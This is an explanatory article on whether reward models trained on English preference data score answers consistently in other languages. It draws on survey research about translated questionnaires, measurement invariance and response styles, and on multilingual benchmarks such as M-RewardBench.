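# Do preference models learned in one language reward the same behaviour in another?

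## What a preference model is and what agreement between languages means

A preference model, also called a reward model, scores a language model's answers. It learns to do this from the choices of people who compare answers and mark the better one. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, so users get more of the kinds of answers that score well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe current preference datasets as almost exclusively English. But chatbots also serve people in many other languages, and often the same reward model scores those answers too.

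Suppose a user in India asks a chatbot in English how to cope with the death of a parent, and the next day asks the same thing in Hindi. Each time there are two draft answers. Answer A talks about rest, friends and the passing of time, while answer B offers comfort from the user's religious faith. (The contrast comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss".) The reward model scores both answers in each language. If A scores higher in English and B scores higher in Hindi, training will push the chatbot towards A in English and B in Hindi. This could be a fault caused by the model handling Hindi badly, but it could also reflect a real difference in what people want when they write in Hindi.

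### From comparisons to scores

Nobody has managed to write down a general rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why the method works. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more answers, then marks a preference, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a plain choice before training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternatives shown.

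*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and for each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between six and 36 pairs. The training set for the reward model held 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, although they worked from the same instructions and mostly on English text. Some disagreement between judgements in Hindi and English would therefore appear even if language made no difference.

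The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that in English answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 of every 100 judgements will favour A. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

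The scores start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to predict the annotators' recorded choices. For each choice, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 2 to both would leave the prediction at 82 percent.

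Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself does not change, and only which answer scores highest matters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the chatbot. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm normally subtracts a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only for text like what it has already seen. In RLHF, the size of a score matters as well as its rank, because a gain in reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

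Filtering is the most demanding use because the outcome depends on the level of a single score, not on a comparison between answers. A developer fixes a cut-off, and the system discards every answer that scores below it, for example to keep harmful text away from users. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) note in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that practitioners usually apply one global cut-off broadly.

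### Classifiers, judges and implicit rewards

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) distinguish classifier, generative and implicit reward models in *M-REWARDBENCH*, a benchmark that tests reward models in 23 languages. To build a classifier reward model, developers replace the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. They then fit the whole model to comparisons, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. The InstructGPT reward model was of this type.

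A generative judge is a language model with a written instruction to grade an answer, say from 1 to 5, or to pick the better of two. It doesn't have to be trained on comparisons between answers, although some developers do train models specially for judging. The instruction complicates comparisons between languages because it is also written in a particular language. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges instructions in whichever language they were testing, while their classifier models received only the question and the answer. A gap between a judge's Hindi and English grades can therefore come from the wording of the instructions as well as from the answers.

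An implicit reward has no separate model behind it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, developers train the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, that is, high reward minus a penalty for drift. The best possible chatbot under that objective has a known mathematical form, and one can rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the chatbot:

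r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In this equation, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for answers A and B and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The resulting training rule needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting version.

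Researchers can still calculate a reward from the finished chatbot. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely has an implicit reward of about 0.23, and an answer whose probability has not changed has a reward of zero. Gureja and colleagues used these implicit rewards to test DPO-trained models alongside the other types. Researchers can therefore ask what happens in Hindi for a chatbot trained by DPO on English comparisons, as well as for a classifier.

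### What "the same behaviour" could mean

A reward model can be consistent across languages in how it ranks two answers and in what its scores mean. A separate question is whether the preferred behaviour should be the same in every language. Each of these three issues requires different evidence.

Order is the simplest to check. Researchers use translated benchmarks to see whether the model still puts the same answer first when a pair of answers is translated. They report the results with two measures that are easy to confuse. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the reference-preferred answer higher. Cross-language agreement is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same answer in both languages. A model can be equally accurate in two languages without always rewarding the same answers. For example, if a model is 80 percent accurate in both English and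 Hindi, agreement is 100 percent when it errs on the same pairs in both languages, but only 60 percent when its errors never coincide.

Now suppose that the Hindi versions of A and B score 4.0 and 2.5, against 2.0 and 0.5 in English. The order is the same, and so is the predicted probability of 82 percent, but under a global cut-off of 2.2 both Hindi answers pass and both English answers fail. A constant difference between a model's scores for the same content in two languages may be called a language offset. A test that only compares the answers within each pair cannot detect it. *WildReward* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks check rankings within a prompt, and proposes testing whether answers that users liked outscore answers they disliked across entirely different conversations. For languages, the relevant evidence is an audit of raw scores for identical content. Zhou and colleagues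 carried one out in 23 languages and found Hindi near the top of the scale and English near the bottom.

Whether the preferred behaviour should be the same in both languages depends a lot on the request. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a painkiller needs the same number in Hindi as in English, but the right tone may differ. Hindi has three words for "you", graded by intimacy and respect. A translator of an English answer must choose among them, and comparisons of English answers don't show which one people prefer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes separating properties that hold in any language, such as factual accuracy, from those that take a local form, such as formality. It cites the honorific systems of Japanese and Korean as a reason to doubt that a criterion like "respectfulness" works the same way everywhere.

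Anyone who applies an English-trained reward model to other languages has to take a position on this. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) assume that good English answers are still good after translation into Spanish. They consider this a modest assumption, but allow in a footnote that people may judge culture-specific material differently in different languages. Advice on grief seems a plausible example. Preferences collected from native speakers can show whether it is one, as can experiments with bilingual people. *CARE* (2025), for instance, reports how native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese annotators rated answers to questions about their own and other cultures. Such data can show what people prefer, but developers still have to decide what to reward when people want different things.

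### Language is not culture

In the phrase "English reward model", "English" can refer to the language of the training judgements, the language of the text being scored, or the culture of the people who judged. Wu and colleagues call the language of the reward model the source language and the language in which it is used the target language, but neither term covers culture.

InstructGPT's training data was over 96 percent English, yet among the contractors who reported a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and only 17 percent American. A reward model trained on English text therefore does not necessarily reflect American preferences. Nor can its preferences be attributed simply to Filipinos and Bangladeshis, because OpenAI selected the contractors with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions on what to value. Such a model learns preferences partly from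 the annotators and partly from whoever wrote the instructions.

India, by contrast, is one country with several languages. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and their Indian participants read the material in Hindi or English. In all five countries people differed widely in whether they preferred secular or traditional answers, so there is no single Indian preference for a reward model to match. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that gender, class and ethnicity also shape a person's perspective, and that who gives the feedback can significantly influence the resulting model.

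*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people yields a single score that depends on who was in the sample and how the developer combined their choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem. For example, if 60 percent of annotators prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a score difference of about 0.41 in favour of A. Best-of-n selection between the two then returns A every time, so the minority's preference has no effect on the output. If the developer hired a different panel for Hindi and that panel split 40 to 60, the selection would return B in Hindi. This would look like an effect of language, although the change of panel caused it.

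Chatbots also tie language to culture in the answers they write. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice that contained no cultural cues, put them to five models in English, Hindi and four other languages, and translated the non-English answers back into English. A language model acting as judge still matched most answers to the culture associated with the language of the request. The judge had only six broad labels to choose from, such as "Indian" and "English/Western", so the result reveals little about how deep the differences went. But it does mean that the bilingual user's two requests would probably not produce the same A and B. A difference in scores could therefore come from the answers rather than the scoring. To isolate the scoring, researchers have to translate the same answers into each language, so the comparison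 depends on the quality of the translation.

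## What survey research knows about translated questions and answering habits

Survey researchers had to compare judgements across languages long before anyone trained a reward model. Projects such as the World Values Survey ask people in many countries the same questions. If average agreement with a statement is 3.8 out of 5 in one language and 3.5 in another, researchers would not conclude from these figures alone that the two groups hold different opinions. The translated statement may have a slightly different meaning, and people in different countries also use answer scales differently.

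### Translating the question

A translated question has translation equivalence if it asks for the same thing as the original, and the words on the answer scale need to be equivalent too. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, cite research from 1996 that measured the strength of rating words. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" scored 87. The Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good". A customer who thinks a product deserves about 88 would probably tick "very good" on the English form, but might choose something weaker than "good" on the Japanese form. Two equally satisfied groups could then get different averages, even though the translation is correct by the dictionary.

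Researchers traditionally check a translated questionnaire by back-translation, in which one bilingual person translates the questionnaire, another translates the result back, and the researchers compare the two English versions. Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, describes this process in a study of 24 countries. The team first replaced several questions that proved hard to translate. The translator and back-translator worked separately, then discussed their versions, and usually made changes as a result. They took remaining difficulties to a third bilingual person, and the project coordinator then checked the back-translations for consistency across languages.

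Back-translation lets a coordinator who reads no Hindi check a Hindi questionnaire, but only indirectly. A skilled back-translator can turn a clumsy Hindi sentence into a good English one, which hides the problem. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, report that specialists now prefer a team method called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators each produce a version, then go through both with a reviewer, question by question, and keep one, combine the two or write a new one. An adjudicator signs off the result, and the team tests it on people from the target population and records its decisions for later researchers. Similarly, in their later work, Harzing and colleagues had groups of bilingual students go through each translation sentence by sentence, say whether it sounded natural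 and then compare it with the English. This took at least three hours per language, and up to eight for some, such as Japanese and Chinese.

Even a carefully translated question can bring different things to mind in different countries. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study in five countries that asked how proud people were of their country's social security system. Many Mexican respondents took this to mean public safety, and one commented, "there is a lot of violence". Americans thought mostly of retirement benefits and Spaniards of health benefits. In another study, researchers asked 3,695 people in six countries about the phrase "civil disobedience". Respondents in Canada and the United States associated it with violence, while those in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. People who misread a question this way don't know it, so researchers find out only by asking them to explain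 their answers.

### Measurement invariance

Nobody can observe life satisfaction or an attitude to immigration directly. Researchers infer such a trait from the answers to several questions, and usually assume that each answer depends on the trait in this way:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose trait value is zero, where zero is an agreed reference point such as the average of one group. The loading is how many points the score rises with each unit of the trait. The error covers everything else that affects a particular answer. An instrument has measurement invariance if people with the same trait value get the same expected score in every group or language. Groups can still have different average scores, because their average trait values may differ.

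Suppose a question about life satisfaction has answers from 1 to 7. In English the intercept is 4.0 and the loading is 1.0, so someone with a trait value of 1 has an expected score of 5.0. In Hindi the loading is the same, but the wording is easier to agree with, which raises the intercept to 4.5. An equally satisfied person who answers in Hindi therefore has an expected score of 5.5, and the half-point gap is due entirely to the wording. Because one more unit of the trait adds one point in both languages, a researcher could still ask whether satisfaction rises as steeply with income among Hindi speakers as among English speakers.

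Unequal loadings are a more serious problem. Suppose the Hindi loading were 0.5, with the intercept still at 4.5. An English speaker and a Hindi speaker who both had a trait value of 1 would score 5.0, and the question would seem to work equally well in both languages. But at a trait value of 2, the English score would be 6.0 and the Hindi score 5.5, and at −1, the English score would be 3.0 and the Hindi score 4.0. Hindi speakers would look more moderate only because their version of the question is less sensitive to the trait.

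Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance. Each level adds a requirement and permits more comparisons:

| Level | What is the same in every language | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions measure the same trait | No quantities yet |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How the trait varies with other things, such as age or income |
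| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average levels of the trait as well |

To test the levels, researchers fit the equation to all the groups at once. They first let each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and finally the intercepts as well. A level holds if the extra restriction barely worsens the fit. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, should fall by no more than about 0.01.

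Surveys that cover many countries seldom pass the last step. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance*, find this unsurprising, because the test requires exact equality and can fail over a difference too small to matter. Many researchers now accept a weaker standard. Partial invariance requires only that at least two questions have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. Approximate methods allow small differences in all loadings and intercepts, or larger differences in a few.

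Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, used an approximate method to test the invariance of a five-question scale, with answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The structure and the loadings held throughout. The intercepts were partially invariant across all the languages and all but three of the national groups. Earlier research on the scale had mostly found less invariance. In one review, 10 of 11 studies that compared nations found equal loadings at most. Swami and colleagues suspect that people understand life satisfaction differently, and point to interviews in which Germans talked about basic needs, such as a place to live, and Chinese participants about good living conditions, such as a high income.

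The test can also fail to distinguish a habit of giving higher scores to everything from a real difference between groups. Under the equation, a group's average score on a question equals the intercept plus the loading times the group's average trait. If every loading is 1 and the Hindi version raises every intercept by 0.5, the averages are the same as if Hindi speakers were 0.5 units more satisfied. The test detects the problem only if some questions shift by a different amount from the others.

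### Response styles

Survey researchers call these habits response styles, meaning tendencies to answer in a certain way whatever the question is about. They include tendencies to agree (acquiescent style), to disagree (disacquiescent style), to choose the ends of the scale (extreme style) and to choose the centre (middle style). Researchers usually measure a style by counting, for example by taking the share of a person's answers that fall on the midpoint.

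*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarises a comparison of answering habits in 26 countries. Japanese respondents agreed least and chose the middle of the scale most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle and avoided the extremes, whereas those in Malaysia and India did nearly the opposite. Habits also differed within Malaysia, where respondents of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and respondents in China and Hong Kong.

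A researcher can try to correct for these habits by expressing each answer relative to the same person's other answers, but this may also remove real differences. Someone who cares about everything on a list looks just like someone who ticks high numbers out of habit. Harzing and colleagues note that the correction is advisable only when a questionnaire covers many different topics, since a person is unlikely to hold equally strong views on all of them.

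### Students who answered in English or in their own language

Many international surveys avoid translation by using English with everyone who can read it. Harzing's study in 24 countries tested whether this changes the answers. The participants were 3,419 university students, mostly in their final year of a business course. Within each country, collaborators randomly gave half the students the questionnaire in English and half in their native language. The 68 questions covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing optional courses.

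Students from different countries gave much more similar answers in English than in their native languages. For each question, Harzing calculated an F-value, which compares the differences between countries with the differences among students within a country. It was higher in the native-language version for 64 of the 68 questions, and the drop in English was statistically significant for 58 of them. For the importance of challenging work, the F-value was 21.4 in the native languages and 6.0 in English. Harzing had expected the questions about reasons for choosing a course to be neutral, but they also showed a substantial, if slightly weaker, effect.

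Harzing's main explanation is cultural accommodation, meaning that people unconsciously adapt their answers to the culture they associate with a language. Researchers have also tested this idea in experiments with bilingual people. A lack of confidence in English could have a similar effect if it makes people choose answers nearer the middle of the scale. Translation errors could also enlarge the differences between countries. Everyone who answered in English read the same words, while the other students read translations into 18 languages, and each imperfect translation could push one country's answers away from the rest. Harzing argues that errors in single questions would matter little across 68 questions and 24 countries. But many small errors, spread over many translations, could still raise the F-values. The experiment shows that the language of a questionnaire affects the answers,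 but not which version comes closer to what students think.

In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, an earlier paper on 14 of these countries, Harzing (2004) compared the two language groups within each country. She adjusted the answers for each student's use of the scale and kept only the comparisons in which a country's students differed from British students. The English and native-language groups still differed in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, 16 of 34 on the ideal job and 5 of 21 on course choices. So language affected which things students considered more important, as well as how they used the scale.

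### Rating and ranking

If the answer scale causes part of the problem, a different format might reduce it. Harzing and colleagues compared three formats in 16 countries, again with English and native-language versions. Between 2001 and 2003, 1,965 undergraduates rated 18 features of an ideal job on a 5-point scale. In 2005 and 2006, 1,714 MBA students rated 29 features on a 7-point scale and also ranked solutions to management problems. In one, a manager's superior misdescribes a product in front of clients, and students choose the best three of seven responses. The options range from politely correcting the superior to doing nothing because any action would make the superior lose face.

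When the scale changed from five points to seven, middle answers fell from 21.2 to 13.2 percent and extreme answers from 28.2 to 23.2 percent. Much of this would be expected simply from adding options. If people spread their answers evenly, the midpoint would attract 20 percent of them on a 5-point scale and 14.3 percent on a 7-point scale, and the two end points together would attract 40 and 28.6 percent. Extreme answers therefore fell by less than even spreading would predict. More usefully, countries became more alike in these habits, especially in their use of the midpoint. Differences in how readily people agreed or disagreed shrank less.

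Ranking removes all these styles, since nobody can put every option at the top or in the middle. It also changed which countries looked similar. In the rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada, as earlier research on culture would suggest. In the ratings, it was closest to Malaysia, and Harzing and colleagues think this kind of grouping mainly reflects shared answering habits.

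Ranking did not remove the effect of language, however. The table gives the loss of differences between countries when students answered in English instead of their native language:

| Format | Average reduction in the measure of country differences | Items with a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point rating | 46% | 72% |
| 7-point rating | 32% | 69% |
| Ranking | 31% | 25% |

The reduction for rankings was 31 percent, practically the same as for 7-point ratings, although Harzing and colleagues call it "very small indeed". Rankings did better only on the share of items with a significant reduction. A close comparison is risky because the percentages for ratings are based on an F-value and those for rankings on a chi-square value.

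The comparison between formats has other weaknesses, which Harzing and colleagues acknowledge. Undergraduates, generally aged 21 or 22, used the 5-point scale, whereas the MBA students averaged 32 and answered two to five years later. The same MBA students gave both the rankings and the 7-point ratings, but one format covered management problems and the other covered ideal jobs. A cleaner test would ask similar people about the same topic and vary only the format. The advantage of ranking is well founded for response styles, where it follows from the format, but it will remain much less certain for language until someone runs such a test.

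### How much invariance is enough?

Some researchers think their field worries too much about invariance. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), the political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart argue that the main criterion for a measure's validity should be whether it is related to other things as theory predicts. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objects that researchers discard measures with strong "external linkages" only because answers to the questions do not correlate with each other in the same way everywhere.

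Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, trace much of the problem to the arithmetic of scales with a fixed top and bottom. If half the people in one country say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. If 50 percent in another country say yes to one question and 95 percent to the other, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. A test for equal patterns of association may then fail even though everyone understood both questions. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently, and that the failure makes little difference to how a measure relates to other variables.

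They also question whether the factor equation suits values at all. In that equation, the trait causes the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. An index can instead be a sum of components that need not be closely correlated, as when a researcher combines income and education into a measure of social status.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reject these arguments in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They argue that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as a sum of components, and that their objection about the ends of the scale fails to consider factor models designed for answers in ordered categories. They add that a researcher who checks a measure against other variables in several countries already assumes that the measure is comparable. Welzel and colleagues stood by their position in *Against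 the Mainstream*, which presents a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce failures of invariance.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a middle position. They agree that factor tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions, but they use simulations and survey data to show that correlations can be biased even when they match expectations. For example, if some people agree with everything, two unrelated questionnaires will appear related.

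Meuleman and colleagues have the better case on comparisons of averages. Adding half a point to every score in one country leaves all correlations within that country unchanged, so strong correlations there cannot show that its average is comparable with another country's. Correlations across countries are more informative, because random shifts would tend to weaken them. But the shifts may not be random. In Harzing's comparison of 26 countries, acquiescence correlated with cultural characteristics such as collectivism, and such a shift could create the correlation a researcher expects. Welzel and colleagues are right on a narrower point, that a failed test is a reason to look for the cause, which need not be a difference in meaning.

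### What carries over to preference labels

Survey methods were developed for people who answer questions about themselves. Annotators judge texts, and a reward model is not a respondent with attitudes. What follows is therefore an analogy, although the factor equation makes it fairly exact in one respect. Suppose an annotator scores answers A and B separately, and the trait is now the quality of an answer. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

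score of A − score of B = loading × (quality of A − quality of B) + difference in errors

Comparing two answers removes the intercept, which is an annotator's general tendency to score high or low. An annotator who would give the answers 5 and 4 prefers the same one as a stricter colleague who would give them 4 and 3. This is the advantage of asking for comparisons, but it also means they hide any tendency for scores to be higher overall in one language than in another.

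Some answering habits still affect judgements when annotators compare two answers. When annotators mark how much better an answer is, those with an extreme style will choose "much better" more often, and those with a middle style may report more ties. Reducing the labels to a plain choice removes the differences in strength, but it cannot recover a preference from a tie. The order of the answers can also affect the choice. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, quote a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose the option in one particular position up to 92 percent of the time. Developers who use a generative judge can present each pair in both orders and combine the results. They would need to do this in every language, because a preference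 for one position measured in English may be weaker or stronger in Hindi.

Much of the English preference data comes from people whose first language isn't English, such as the Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors who worked on InstructGPT. If these annotators behave like the students in Harzing's studies, their English labels may differ less from Americans' labels than labels in their own languages would. This remains a guess, because none of Harzing's studies involved judging a chatbot's answers.

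Having annotators compare two answers does not protect against differences in meaning. Annotators can misread a word in their instructions, just as Mexican respondents misread "social security". Translating the answers can also bias the comparison, because the intercept cancels only if translation shifts both scores by the same amount. If the advice about rest and friends reads stiffly in Hindi while the religious answer reads naturally, annotators may prefer the religious one for its style, and their labels will seem to show a difference in values.

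## Tests of whether the same answer is preferred after translation

The most direct way to compare a reward model's preferences in two languages is to give it the same pair of answers in both. Researchers take an English prompt with two answers, one of which people have marked as better, and translate all three. They check whether the reward model still scores that answer higher. The content stays the same as far as the translation allows, so a different choice points to an effect of language.

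### M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They used Google Translate, and people then reviewed the results. The team dropped prompts whose translations contained several errors and prompts that work only in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also dropped some programming tasks that machine translation handles badly. This left 2,869 pairs per language: 296 from ordinary chats, 407 from harder chats, 736 about safety and 1,430 that require reasoning in mathematics or programming. Each pair kept the label from the English original that marks the better answer.

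The 23 languages do not include English, the point of comparison. (The published list has only 22 names, apparently because Chinese counts twice, once for each script.) They include Spanish, German, Hindi, Hebrew and Vietnamese. All have at least a moderate amount of text available, so the benchmark provides no evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Telugu.

Gureja and colleagues selected 25 models and published full results for 23, comprising 14 generative judges, five chatbots trained by DPO and four classifiers. The generative judges received English instructions that specified the language of the question and of the expected answers.

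Every model did worse in the other languages than in English. Generative judges lost about 3 percent on average and 6 percent at worst. Classifiers and implicit reward models lost more than 8 percent on average, and the worst of each type lost more than 13 percent. Accuracy varied between languages much more for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the study, ranged from 81.9 percent in Persian to 85.2 percent in French. The classifier Tülu 2.5 13B chose correctly in 75.2 percent of pairs in Portuguese but only 56.3 percent in Hindi, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

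For the ten models with the best multilingual scores, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat, 5.6 on harder chat, 6.0 on safety and 2.3 on reasoning. The smaller drop on reasoning makes sense because the solution to an equation is the same in every language. Most of the drop on ordinary chat came from the three models that are not generative judges, which lost between 10 and 21 points each. None of the seven generative judges lost more than 2.8 points there.

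Gureja and colleagues take these results as a sign that generative judges carry over better to new languages. The comparison is not quite fair, because the generative judges include GPT-4 Turbo and open models with up to 104 billion parameters, whereas the classifiers are all fairly small. Several small generative judges also had steady scores across languages, so size cannot be the whole explanation. But steady scores mean little if a model is weak. Qwen1.5 4B Chat, one of the implicit reward models, scored between 50.9 and 54.9 percent in every language, which is so close to the 50 percent expected from guessing that its accuracy had little room to fall.

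M-RewardBench also contains 800 pairs that test whether a model can recognise the better of two translations between English and German or Chinese. Human translators rated the translations. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better German translation of an English text in 95 percent of the easy pairs, but in 66 percent of the pairs with closer ratings. Judging translations well is different from keeping the same preferences across languages, but a model that misses differences between two German translations may also miss them between two German answers.

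### Scores of newer models

The models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested newer ones on the same benchmark in *CROCO*. The generative judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 90.8 percent over the 23 languages, compared with 83.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. Magistral Small, another generative judge, scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo, at 78.9.

The most interesting result comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a 2025 classifier that averaged 88.2 percent. Its developers trained it only on English preferences, but started from a multilingual language model. The best classifier in the original study averaged 76.2 percent. Skywork scored between 90.2 and 91.3 percent in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87 percent in the remaining languages. Qwen3.6's averages for these two groups of languages differ by less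 than one point.

*CROCO* does not include English scores for these models. A comparison for several others appears in a paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*:

| Model | M-RewardBench, 23 languages (%) | RewardBench, English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.1 | 88.8 |
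| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 88.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 84.5 | 88.8 |

Most of the models tested lost less than three points outside English. However, the same model can score differently in different studies. GPT-4o scored 85.8 percent in these tests and 81.1 percent in the original study, a difference larger than any gap in the table. Comparing English with other languages within one study is therefore safer than comparing models across studies.

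### Why accuracy is not agreement

A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right in both English and Hindi may make the same choice in both languages on 60 to 100 of them, depending on how many of its errors coincide. If the errors are independent, a fifth of the 20 English errors, or four, will also be errors in Hindi. The model is then right in both languages on 64 pairs and wrong in both on four, so it makes the same choice on 68.

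Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if the two sets of choices were unrelated but each kept its own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for less than that.

The value depends on how researchers code the choices. They can record whether the model was right or wrong on each pair. With 80 percent right in both languages, chance matches make up 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the total. Or they can record whether the model chose the first or the second answer, keeping the order the same in both languages. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, and the model chooses each position about equally often, p_e is 0.5. The same behaviour then yields different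 kappas:

| Errors shared by both languages | Pairs with the same choice | Kappa, coded right or wrong | Kappa, coded by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 60 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 20 | 68 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 12 of 20 | 84 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Coding choices by position measures how consistently the model picks the same answers after translation, while coding them as right or wrong measures whether its errors fall on the same pairs. Kappa can therefore be zero under right-or-wrong coding even when the model makes the same choice in 68 of 100 pairs.

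Gureja and colleagues measured agreement between each model's choices in English and its choices in each other language using Cohen's kappa, then averaged the results. Every model made some choices that differed from its English ones, mostly in chat and less often in reasoning and safety. The most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6 percent accuracy against 71.8 for Llama 3 70B, but Llama had the higher kappa.

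This example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but part of the difference could come from how the choices were coded, which Gureja and colleagues do not specify. Suppose both models made the same choice as in English in 85 percent of pairs, and each was as accurate in English as in the other languages. Coding the choices by position would give both a kappa of about 0.70. Coding them as right or wrong would give Gemma 0.58 and Llama 0.63, because a more accurate model's choices would be expected to match more often by chance. Llama may really have been more consistent, but confirming that would require the raw share of matching choices, which future studies could publish next to kappa.

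### Judges that grade one answer at a time

Developers also use generative judges to grade single answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, reach the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used parallel datasets for question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue, covering 25 languages in all. The judges either marked an answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater.

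They report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main results average 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Judgements in European languages tended to agree better with those in English, while one judge's kappa between Telugu and English on mathematics problems was only 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specially for multilingual use. Asking for a short explanation helped a little, raising the kappa of GPT-4o's grades from 0.25 to 0.32 on one dataset.

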